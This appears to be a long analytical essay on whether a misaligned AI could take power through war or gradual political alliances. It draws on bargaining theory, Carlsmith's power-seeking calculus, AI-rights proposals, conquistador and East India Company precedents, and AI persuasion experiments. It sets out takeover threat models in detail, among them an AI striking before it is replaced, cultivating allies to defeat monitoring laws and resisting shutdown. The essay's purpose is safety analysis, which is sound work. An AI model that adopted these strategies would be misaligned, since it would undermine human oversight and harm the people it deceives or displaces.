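In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AIs that can reason strategically, have goals in conflict with ours and are about as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with us.

Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about their chances of winning a conflict. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. AIs may also analyse the same evidence differently from humans. Many people may assume that AIs will always be obedient tools, which amounts to putting humanity's chance of victory at 100 percent, and so see no reason to bargain. Each side could also bluff, and bluffing works better when nobody has a reliable estimate to check it against.

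He also expects large shifts in power, because more data and computing power make AI systems more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may help to improve themselves. Sudden shifts worry him most, because Fearon later argued that rational opponents may still be able to bargain through gradual ones. Some deals would themselves shift power. In the 1967 war, whoever held the Golan Heights gained a military advantage, which made the territory hard to divide. Goldstein thinks an AI's freedom to improve itself would pose the same problem, as would an off-switch, since an AI that accepts one has given up much of its ability to insist on anything else.

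His third concern is that a war would be hard to limit once it started. Human enemies have often limited wars by stopping at a river or sparing each other's cities, because each side could see the other's restraint. An AI may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may be in human cities.

Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes:

- For disagreement about the odds, he suggests better measurement of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AIs.
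- For shifts in power, he would limit how fast AI abilities grow and restrict AIs' ability to improve AI systems.
- To help limit a war, he would make AIs more like humans, for instance by separating civilian from military systems or giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica.
- To make peace more valuable, he suggests more trade between humans and AIs, and a place for AIs in democratic institutions.

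He would also like AIs to have varied designs, which would make it hard for them to act together, and a strong national identity within a human state. National identity might prevent a war between all humans and all AIs, but it would make the political problem worse, because a misaligned AI that a country regards as its own already has a powerful ally. Giving AIs votes carries the same risk, since the political argument is about an AI that wins through lawful institutions. Better measurement and slower growth reduce the danger of war without this drawback, and they also help people who are arguing about whether to shut a system down.

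Goldstein deliberately leaves out conflicts among interest groups within a state because he thinks we can say little about such groups in advance. That is reasonable for predicting wars, but a long political fight depends on those conflicts.

### A simple model of delay

How much time such a fight could take before it was lost depends on how fast each side grows. A deliberately crude model, offered only as an illustration, makes the relationship clear. Suppose the AI's strength doubles every *d* months and human defensive strength doubles every *h* months, and that humans start out *R* times stronger. The AI has to make up log₂(*R*) doublings, and it gains 1/*d* − 1/*h* doublings on its opponents each month. It therefore overtakes them after

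log₂(*R*) / (1/*d* − 1/*h*) months.

If humans start 16 times stronger, the AI has four doublings to make up. If the AI's strength doubles every 6 months and human defences double every 24, the AI gains an eighth of a doubling on humans each month and overtakes them after 32 months.

| Human lead at the start | AI doubles every | Defences double every | AI overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 6 months | 24 months | 32 months |
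| 32 times | 6 months | 24 months | 40 months |
| 16 times | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 16 times | 12 months | 24 months | 96 months |
| 16 times | 6 months | 7 months | 168 months |
| 16 times | 6 months | 6 months | never |

Doubling the human lead gives humans only 8 more months, whereas nearly matching the AI's growth gives them more than a decade. So a great deal depends on whether the AI's opponents have AI systems of their own that they can trust, which could bring *h* close to *d*.

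Whether society acts in time depends on how quickly it reaches a decision, as well as on when the AI would overtake it. Suppose the dispute has a 2 percent chance each month of ending in a decision to stop the AI. The chance that it is still unsettled is 52 percent after 32 months and 14 percent after 96 months. With a 5 percent monthly chance, these figures fall to 19 percent and less than 1 percent. The argument that a long political fight could be lost therefore requires slow politics as well as fast AI growth, and both speeds have to be estimated from evidence.

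This result depends heavily on the assumption that every doubling of the AI's strength takes the same time. If each doubling took 20 percent less time than the one before, because the AI was helping to improve itself, it would overtake its opponents after about 20 months instead of 32. If each doubling took 20 percent longer, it would come within about 10 percent of its opponents and then fall behind again, never overtaking them. So a small disagreement about whether AI progress speeds itself up can decide whether the model predicts defeat or safety.

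The model also assumes that the AI's opponents lose once it becomes stronger than they are, but the real threshold could be higher or lower. If the AI had to be four times as strong as its opponents to take over, it would need 48 months. But if it could threaten a catastrophe with only a quarter of their strength, it would become too dangerous to attack after 16 months.

Allies can change these dates more than growth does. If the AI starts with a strength of 1 and humanity with 16, the AI overtakes after 32 months. If half of humanity stays neutral, humanity's lead falls to 8 to 1 and the AI overtakes after 24 months. If that half instead puts all its strength behind the AI, the AI's side leads 9 to 8 from the first day. Real allies would seldom commit all their strength, especially those who don't know they are helping. Even so, *R* depends on how many people are willing to fight as well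 as on the technology, and that number can change during the dispute.

Suppose that in the 32-month case a government freezes the AI's computing power, which stops its growth completely from month 12 to month 36, while human defences continue to improve. The AI then overtakes in month 64. The 24-month freeze delays it by 32 months because the AI must also make up for the improvement in defences during the freeze. If the freeze also halts the defences, perhaps because defenders need the same chips, it delays the AI by only 24 months. If the defences keep improving but better software provides half of the AI's growth, the AI still doubles during the freeze, but only every 12 months. It then overtakes in month 48, a delay of 16 months.

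A freeze has a political advantage over a shutdown. The hospital can keep using the AI and the company can keep charging for it, so fewer people have a reason to object. A freeze also weakens the case for a preventive attack, since humans who expect the odds to stay the same next year have less reason to fight now. But a company that planned to sell a stronger version would still lose money, and the AI would lose its best prospect. An AI that saw a freeze coming might act before it began. A freeze is also useless if copies of the AI run on computers the government cannot reach.

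### When seeking power pays

The delay model assumes that the AI wants to compete with humans. In a 2025 essay on when to worry about power-seeking, Carlsmith says that his earlier work was too vague about this. Power is useful for many goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence, but that gives an AI only some reason to seek it, and the AI might have better reasons not to. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further and argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the case for existential risk.

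Carlsmith compares the AI's best plan for gaining power against its makers' wishes with its best alternative. In symbols, seeking power pays when

*P* × *S* + (1 − *P*) × *F* > *B*,

where *P* is the chance of success, *S* is the value of success after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about getting there, *F* is the value of trying and failing, and *B* is the value of the best peaceful option. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and live under a false name. She might refuse because she likes her job, has little use for the money, thinks theft is wrong or is afraid of prison. Any of these could also hold back an AI.

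Most of this calculation doesn't matter for an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. It is almost sure to succeed, so it can ignore *F*, and it has so many ways to succeed that it can probably find one it doesn't mind. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic argument for AI risk relies on this extreme case. The AI in the political argument is weaker, since otherwise it wouldn't need allies, so its calculation could easily favour peace.

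Building alliances that look lawful may make an AI more willing to try for power, because failure becomes less harmful to it. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, its best peaceful option is worth 50, and a failed attempt is worth 0 because its owner deletes it. The AI then needs a better than 50 percent chance of success. If it would only lose a lawsuit or a contract and carry on, the value of failure, *F*, might be 40, and any chance above about 17 percent would be enough. A failed attempt to break out of a data centre usually leads to deletion, whereas a failed attempt to win over a trade association usually leaves the AI able to carry on.

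This advantage has limits. Winning over one more trade association doesn't give the AI control of the future. If success at this step is worth only 55, the AI needs a 67 percent chance of success to justify trying, even though it still loses little by failing. It loses much more if investigators discover what the alliance was for, because a plan that looked like ordinary business then becomes evidence of misalignment. The AI or its allies will also probably have to refuse an order openly at some point. Failure at that step would be as bad for the AI as in the earlier case, although by then it may have enough support to succeed.

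Building alliances also takes patience. Carlsmith points out that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task gains nothing by hacking into extra computers it has no time to use. Many jobs we want AIs to do are nearly as short, and he sees little commercial reason to build systems that care about the unlimited future. But he thinks some jobs will need longer horizons, such as helping a company grow over five years. An AI that cultivates politicians through several elections needs goals that extend at least that far ahead, so gaining power through alliances requires a more unusual kind of AI than quickly stealing computing power does.

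Waiting can be risky for the AI too. Suppose it could try to take power now with a 30 percent chance of success, or wait a year and have a 60 percent chance if its owner hasn't replaced it by then. If the chance of replacement is 30 percent, waiting gives it a 42 percent chance overall, so it should wait. If the chance of replacement is 60 percent, waiting gives it only a 24 percent chance, so it should act now. AI companies routinely retire old models, and an AI that is about to lose its position to a successor has good reason to hurry, even if AIs in general are getting stronger relative to humans.

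Carlsmith thinks we will probably reach a "global vulnerability condition", in which people keep their power only because AIs choose not to take it or because active safeguards stop them. He distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes the options it has. A political fight threatens option control in particular. If an AI's allies defeat a law that requires monitoring, the AI gains options even though its abilities haven't changed.

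### AIs that seek power without a workable plan

All of this assumes that the AI calculates reasonably well, but *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) describes one that doesn't. Taylor suggests that a model could come to want power for its own sake, either because rewards during training strengthened that desire or because the model took on a character that has it. The same model might be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a successful hack would bring it closer to gaining power. It could then carry out dangerous steps in a plan with no plausible chance of working.

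Taylor expects this danger to arrive earlier than the danger from AIs that seek power rationally. *P* in Carlsmith's inequality would be close to zero, and the AI would act anyway. Making the peaceful option more attractive might do nothing to stop it, so Taylor puts more weight on option control.

For the political argument, this is partly good news. An AI that breaks into a power company for no sensible reason gives the public the kind of clear incident that a patient AI would avoid, and a system with such poor judgement is unlikely to manage a coalition for ten years. But the incident could do serious harm, and people might wrongly conclude from it that misaligned AIs are clumsy and easy to catch.

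### Making peace more attractive

If an AI does respond to incentives, people could try to raise the value of *B*. In the most developed proposal, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that capable AIs should have the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. Under present law an AI is its owner's property. An owner has strong reason to delete or retrain a system that shares 40 percent of the owner's goals if a replacement would share 80 percent. The AI therefore expects to be deleted or retrained and has little to lose by resisting.

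The model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Threatening the AI with further punishment doesn't deter it, since it already expects to be deleted.

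A simple right not to be deleted might help, but only under favourable assumptions. Suppose humans exploit the AI without destroying it, taking 3,500 of the lone attacker's 5,000 and leaving the AI 1,500. The AI obeys because fighting would bring it only 1,000, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a lone attacker gains only 3,999, the right fails. Giving the AI the 1,000 it needs would leave humans with 2,999, so they would rather leave it alone, and the AI would then attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans would keep granting a right that leaves them with less the more generous it is.

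Contracts are different because both sides gain from each one. An AI might provide a cancer treatment in return for some computing power to use as it likes. Courts could not enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the victims of a breach might not be alive to sue, but they can enforce millions of small contracts, and the gains add up. If trade added 500 a year to each side's payoff, the 3,000 from peace would grow to 5,000 after four years, which is as much as a successful surprise attack would bring, and peace would be worth more after that.

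Even then, peace isn't guaranteed. With large enough gains from trade, the dilemma becomes a game in which each side wants to cooperate if the other cooperates and to attack if the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help here, by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

An amnesty or a promise of company shares would also raise *B*. In the earlier example, with *F* at 40, increasing *B* from 50 to 60 raises the chance of success that the AI needs from 17 to 33 percent. Paying AIs to admit unintended goals could encourage false confessions.

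A smaller offer would be enough to keep the peace if developers could train AIs to be risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same average result. Suppose a takeover would bring an AI 100 units of resources and a failed attempt would bring none. An AI that cares only about the average would accept 50 units instead of a 50 percent chance of takeover. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its resources, it would accept 25. At a 10 percent chance of success, the two amounts are 10 and 1, but at 90 percent they are 90 and 81. Risk aversion greatly reduces the offer needed while the AI is weak but hardly reduces it once the AI is strong, so a deal of this kind is worth much more near the start of a dispute than near the end.

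Risk aversion can also backfire if the peaceful option is a gamble. Suppose an obedient AI has an even chance of receiving 50 units or being deleted, and a foreign government offers it a guaranteed 16. An AI that cares only about the average payoff stays, because staying is worth 25, but a risk-averse AI that values the gamble at only 12.5 leaves. Developers who wanted a risk-averse AI to be peaceful would have to make its future fairly secure, and they would also need a way to check that it was risk-averse.

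Salib and Goldstein accept that rights and money would also make the AI stronger, since it could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or influence. But they argue that an AI able to win a war may still prefer not to fight one. War would destroy factories and crops, humans facing defeat might destroy more out of spite, and the AI would lose its trading partners. Even an AI that was better than people at every task could gain by leaving them to maintain its servers while it used its own time for something more valuable. These incentives would fail only if the AI could win with almost no losses and had no use for human work.

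Salib and Goldstein would also attach conditions to AI rights. The law could stop recognising an AI's contracts and property if the AI used its wealth to increase its ability to harm humans. AIs would have no right to improve themselves or copy themselves freely, and no general right to privacy. With those limits, Salib and Goldstein think rights are much more likely to reduce the risk of conflict than to raise it.

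This answers the objection fairly well for a war, but less well for a political fight, in which the AI might never attack anyone. An AI with lawful income could fund candidates, employ thousands of people and hire the best lawyers to contest its own shutdown, and it is hard to say which of these would increase its ability to do harm. In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a participant who had argued against expecting violent takeovers similarly conceded that the argument did not cover a peaceful one, in which people handed over control voluntarily. In the delay model, the AI's income could shorten its doubling time, and its spending could shrink the human lead.

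One advantage of giving AIs legal rights is that an AI with its own bank account has less need to work through people who conceal its role. If it has no general right to privacy, investigators can see where the money goes. Governments could also let AIs trade but forbid them from spending money on politics, as many countries restrict donations from foreigners, though an AI's suppliers and customers could still lobby for it.

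Paying the AI later would help more. If a trustee holds the money until the dispute is over, the AI cannot use it to buy supporters during the dispute. But an AI that agrees to wait has to trust humans to pay.

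## Historical cases of small outsiders who won through local allies

Several times in history, a small group of outsiders has come to rule a much larger society with the help of local people who had their own reasons for helping. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three cases from the early sixteenth century to argue against the assumption that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

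### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer the Aztec empire and its several million people. He found allies among groups who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor Montezuma hostage. The inhabitants drove him out in the summer of 1520, but he returned with a large allied army and captured the city in August 1521.

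Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor Atahualpa in an ambush, gave orders through him for months, killed him, and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. The Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572.

The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Following a plan from 1506, he seized ports around the Indian Ocean to give Portugal control of the region's trade. Kokotajlo considers the plan complete by 1513, and thinks Afonso, like the other two, could not have succeeded without exploiting local conflicts to gain allies.

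Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly if its technology and diplomacy are better than its opponents', even if not by much. The conquerors did this while knowing little about the places they invaded and fighting one another. He guesses that their diplomatic advantage came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with anyone like them.

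In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process. The outsider persuades some people to obey, wins a battle with their help, and uses the victory to recruit more. In his 2020 essay, he suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, in which the side with advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge. This is close to the political argument, except that war settles the dispute.

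One reader of the talk compared conquest to an epidemic. If the conqueror gains more followers from each victory than he loses in winning it, conquest continues until nobody is left to recruit, so the size of the final empire depends more on the size of the society than on the original advantage. That would explain how a modest advantage could have an enormous result. It also means that a slightly smaller advantage might achieve nothing, and that of two expeditions with nearly the same equipment, one could win an empire and the other could be massacred.

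### Checking the numbers

Historians broadly confirm that the invading forces were small. Cortés had about 450 men, of whom only 300 marched inland at first, according to Hassig's *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (2016). Daniel's *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs* gives 508 soldiers and 100 sailors. Pizarro had 167 men according to Wiener's *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)* and about 180 according to Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025). Lakeman adds that reinforcements later brought each man's force to more than 1,000.

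The number of allies matters more. According to Hassig, three armies attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 native soldiers. Kirkus Reviews reports that the historian Matthew Restall estimates native soldiers outnumbered Spaniards 200 to 1 in the fight against the Aztecs, and that the whole coalition outnumbered the enemy by four or five to one.

| | Kokotajlo | Other accounts |
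|---|---|---|
| Cortés's men on landing | about 500 | about 450 (Hassig); 508 soldiers and 100 sailors (Daniel) |
| Spaniards in the final assault | about 1,000 | about 600 in the three land armies (Hassig) |
| Their native allies | 80,000 to 200,000 | 60,000 to 75,000 (Hassig); 200 per Spaniard (Restall, in Kirkus Reviews) |
| Aztec defenders | 80,000 to 300,000 | a fifth to a quarter of the attackers' number (Restall, in Kirkus Reviews) |
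| Pizarro's men on arrival | 168 | 167 (Wiener); about 180 (Lakeman) |

If Restall is right, the larger army won the siege. Kokotajlo acknowledges the allies' role and has put their share of Cortés's army at 98 percent. But a coalition of 100,000 conquering an empire, with its smallest member taking most of the winnings, is a very different event from 500 men conquering one. The coalition's victory is much closer to what a misaligned AI with human allies would have to achieve.

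Afonso's record was more mixed than Kokotajlo's summary suggests. He took Goa in 1510, lost it within months and had to retake it. He captured Malacca in 1511, but his attack on Aden failed in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals. He did not secure Hormuz until 1515. He also sought ports rather than whole empires, and the Portuguese had a large advantage in ships and guns at sea.

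### What the allies wanted

Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades and was losing. Its army fought the Spaniards for weeks in September 1519. By Hassig's account, Cortés had lost more than 45 men and was nearly out of food, and the Tlaxcaltecs could have destroyed him if they had kept fighting. They offered an alliance instead. Armies in central Mexico had similar weapons and found it hard to break each other's lines. The Spaniards could break those lines, and the much larger Tlaxcaltec force could then attack through the gap.

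So the Tlaxcaltecs recruited Cortés at least as much as he recruited them. Hassig thinks they probably also prompted his massacre of Cholula's nobles the next month, partly to test his loyalty and partly to bring the city back to their side. He doubts that Cortés was in command when large armies were in the field. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, writes that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role.

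The allies misjudged what would come afterwards. Powerful cities in central Mexico took tribute from the places they defeated but mostly let them govern themselves. Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) argues that this is why the allies did not expect the direct rule that Spain went on to impose. According to Kokotajlo, the Spanish broke the treaties they had signed. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, though its leaders had to keep arguing for it by presenting their people as Spain's most loyal friends.

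In 1519 the Tlaxcaltecs correctly saw that the Spaniards were useful and weak, and nobody had to trick them into helping. The alliance still looked good for them in August 1521. *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) describes Tlaxcala and its neighbour Tetzcoco as poised to dominate the region then, with only about a thousand Spaniards present. But the Tlaxcaltecs had judged the outsiders by their strength at the time, and much of the Spaniards' later strength came on ships that had not yet sailed. A government that judges an AI by what it can do today could make the same error.

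Montezuma may have made it too. In Restall's account, he was a capable strategist who thought he could use the Spaniards to strengthen his own rule.

The alliance was also unstable. In late June 1521, the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in one battle and executed them on the main temple, and tens of thousands of allied soldiers went home. They returned in July, when the city was close to falling. The Spaniards hanged one Tlaxcaltec leader for desertion. Hassig suggests that some allies left because the siege ran into the farming season. People who had joined for their own benefit left when the benefit looked doubtful, and one more defeat at that moment might have finished Cortés.

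### Disease, weapons and luck

The main objection to Kokotajlo's essay, raised by Matthew Barnett and another reader, was that Kokotajlo had understated the role of disease. Europeans brought smallpox to people with no immunity. It probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's surviving sons fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett thought that a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than its population. If so, the lesson for AI would be about engineered pandemics and have little to do with diplomacy.

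Kokotajlo's two main replies were that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even if disease had cut the Americans' strength by 90 percent, an outsider facing odds of 10,000 to 1 would still have faced odds of 1,000 to 1. He first added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

The dates partly support each side. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala in September 1519 and seized Montezuma that November, but smallpox didn't reach the Valley of Mexico until October 1520, so disease cannot explain how he won allies or got into the capital. By the time it arrived, however, he had lost the capital and more than 860 Spaniards, and he won only afterwards. Hassig estimates that the epidemic killed about 40 percent of central Mexico's people within a year. It also killed Montezuma's successor before he could restore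 control over the subject cities. The New York Review of Books gives a figure of 90 percent dead, but that covers most of a century.

The claim that the Spanish had only a modest technological advantage is also debatable. Daniel attributes their victories in battle mainly to cavalry and to drilled infantry in close formation, and in one early battle thirteen horsemen routed a huge force. The Aztecs had no riding animals and no practice in stopping cavalry. Kokotajlo answers that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth and that they were nearly destroyed several times. The fighting at Tlaxcala supports his view, since Spanish weapons alone produced only a stalemate there.

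Diplomatic cunning is the weakest part of Kokotajlo's explanation. Much of the evidence for it comes from Cortés, who was writing to his king and had broken the law to be there. According to HistoryNet, Restall calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" and extremely lucky. According to ICT, he blames the Aztec defeat on disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel. Restall may overcorrect, and *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, complained that he sometimes attacks straw men. But if the allies came looking for Cortés, he needed less skill than the traditional story gives him. An AI might likewise need less strategic skill than Kokotajlo supposes, but it would need a society that was already divided.

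### Near defeats and failures

The Spaniards almost lost Peru as well. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom they had installed as puppet emperor, escaped and raised between 100,000 and 200,000 warriors against Cuzco. HistoryNet puts the city's defenders at 196 Spaniards and some 500 Chachapoya and Cañari allies. Manco's high priest urged him to attack at once, but he waited for every contingent to arrive. While 70 Spanish horsemen were away searching for him, the 126 Spaniards left in the city had only 10 horses and would probably have lost to an early assault. The horsemen got back, the attack failed, and two of Manco's brothers later joined the Spanish side with their followers. *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?* (Pringle, 2010) reports a study of skeletons from near Lima, many probably from the 1536 siege of that city, which suggests that Andean people fought for the Spaniards there too.

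Even the successes took a long time to complete. Campaigns in and around the former Aztec empire continued for 26 years after the capital fell. Covey's *Inca apocalypse* treats the conquest of Peru as an attempt that lasted several decades. Mikecz's *Re-Visualizing History* (2026) argues that Spanish writers wrote of domination from a few colonial centres while a vast territory around them remained outside Spanish control.

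Other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four people from the expedition reached Mexico. In Yucatán the Spaniards made a series of unreliable alliances with local dynasties and never controlled the whole peninsula. In Cambodia a small band of Spanish and Portuguese adventurers killed one king in 1596 and helped to enthrone another, much as Pizarro might have done, but rivals at court massacred them three years later. In southern Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553, drove the colonists out of their territory after 1598 and stayed independent until the 1880s. They had no emperor or capital whose capture would have made the rest obey.

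### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company took power more slowly and relied more on formal documents. It had shareholders in London and fortified trading posts in India, and an order from the Mughal emperor let it trade in Bengal without paying customs duty. In 1756 the nawab (provincial ruler) of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it a few months later with ships and soldiers from Madras.

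Clive then joined a plot that had begun at the nawab's court. The Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal, wanted to replace the nawab, and a senior general named Mir Jafar wanted the throne. Mir Jafar promised the Company and its officers enormous payments in return for the Company's help. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, and the nawab had about 50,000. Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators kept most of the nawab's army out of the battle, and the Company won with about 20 dead.

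The new nawab could not pay everything he had promised. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who handed over the revenue of three districts. Mir Qasim then tried to regain control by moving his capital further from Calcutta, training soldiers in European methods, and abolishing customs duties for all merchants, which ended the Company's commercial advantage. War followed in 1763. Mir Qasim allied with the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor, but at Buxar in 1764 about 7,000 Company troops beat their much larger army. The next year the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes in exchange for an annual payment.

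This case fits the political argument better than Mexico does. Most of the Company's gains took legal forms, such as treaties, debt settlements and grants, and its most useful allies were a few bankers and generals with ordinary motives. The Company probably had no plan in 1757 to govern Bengal, so it could succeed by taking each advantage as it arose, without decades of foresight. Delay also helped it. After Plassey, money from Bengal paid for more Indian soldiers, so the coalition that formed seven years later faced a much stronger opponent than Siraj ud-Daulah had. In the delay model's terms, the Company's strength was doubling faster than its rivals'.

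The Company's partners did badly. Mir Qasim had the two heads of the Jagat Seth house killed in 1763, the Company stopped paying the emperor within ten years, and it annexed Awadh in 1856.

But the Company had resources that a newly escaped AI would lack, including a second base at Madras and the help of the British navy. It also answered to a state that could restrain it. Parliament began to regulate its rule in 1773 and ended it in 1858, a century after Plassey, though power then passed to London rather than back to Bengal.

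### Ethiopia, where the locals united in time

In 1889 Italy, which held territory on the Red Sea coast, signed a treaty with Menelik, who became emperor of Ethiopia that year. The treaty made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate in its Italian text but not in its Amharic one, and Menelik renounced it in 1893. Italy hoped to use his rivals against him, above all Mengesha, who ruled Tigray in the north, but Mengesha made peace with Menelik in 1894. In March 1896, at Adwa, an Ethiopian army of about 100,000 from most parts of the country destroyed an Italian force of fewer than 18,000.

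The coalition at Buxar united and still lost, so uniting is not enough. The Ethiopians had two advantages over that coalition. The treaty gave them written proof of what Italy wanted, so they did not have to argue for years about its intentions. The delay also helped them, because Menelik used those years to buy modern rifles, some from Italy. But their victory was temporary. Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas and occupied the country until 1941.

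Kokotajlo has suggested Japan as another exception. When an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force the country open, the Japanese government already knew about the expedition from the Dutch, and Japan modernised without being conquered. He thinks information helped close the gap in experience that had ruined the Aztecs and Incas, though he says Japanese unity or American restraint may have mattered more.

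### How far the cases can be trusted

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his examples. He replied that three such conquerors from one small region in one generation could not be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures relative to their successes. When he began writing, he had not heard of Afonso. He predicted that a third case would exist, looked for one and found Afonso.

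That is some evidence against pure luck, but a search for conquerors leaves out those who failed. The three cases also shared ships, weapons, habits and, in Pizarro's case, a model to copy, so they are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be. Answering a question after his talk, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen failed conquistador parties that wandered the Americas and starved. Three successes would be a rate of 75 percent in four attempts but 10 percent in thirty. Adding the Normans in England, or the Manchus, whom a Chinese general let through the Great Wall in 1644, would lengthen the list of winners without showing how often such attempts succeed. To estimate the rate, someone would have to list the expeditions before knowing how they ended, including those that left few records.

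Selecting cases in which the outsiders won doesn't weaken Kokotajlo's original point. One real counterexample refutes the claim that nobody can take over a society without first being stronger than everyone in it combined, and Mexico and Bengal are both good ones. But the selection matters a great deal to anyone who wants to infer from these cases that such a takeover is likely.

It is also unclear how closely an AI would resemble a foreign power. Cortés had soldiers who could defend themselves, and reinforcements kept arriving by sea. An AI begins on machines that people own and can switch off, and its makers can test it, retrain it and read its messages. The Tlaxcaltecs had no such control over the Spaniards. On the other hand, Cortés needed interpreters to speak with local people, while an AI would know its hosts' languages, laws and history from the start, and it could copy itself rather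 than wait for reinforcements. We can learn more about whether an AI would be skilled at diplomacy by testing it than by studying sixteenth-century conquests.

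## Controlled experiments on persuasion, payment and blackmail

Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, and they have often put models into invented situations where blackmail or price-fixing would benefit the model. They have done much less research on whether an AI can buy someone's help, or keep a supporter for months while other people argue against it.

### Persuasion in a single conversation

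Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI models are more persuasive than skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The project covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

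The human side had several advantages. More than a thousand online workers competed in a four-round tournament, and 87 of the best went on to face the AI models. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their conversations had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have written in their place.

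| Persuaders | Number | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best workers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. No human persuader in the first two experiments, which included all the debaters, did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

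Most of this advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models produced almost 300 words in less than a second. The models did no better than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made them write short messages at human speed. The slowed models made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely.

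This experiment gives little evidence that the models are cunning. They won by supplying more arguments than a person could type, and a slowed model was about as good as a very good debater. That is still impressive, but negotiating with a party leader or timing an offer takes different abilities. A minister who asks for a one-page summary would also remove much of the models' advantage.

The effect also extended to donations. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. However, a pound is a small sum to give up, and Save the Children is an easy cause to like.

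Two large studies from 2025 had already found effects on political opinion. Hause Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by a little over 2 points, according to the website Brewminate, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved voters by about 10. These are points on a 100-point rating scale, so a 4-point shift doesn't mean 4 percent of voters changed sides. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) also reports that the chatbots worked in either direction. The American effect may have been smaller because most voters already had firm opinions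 of both candidates.

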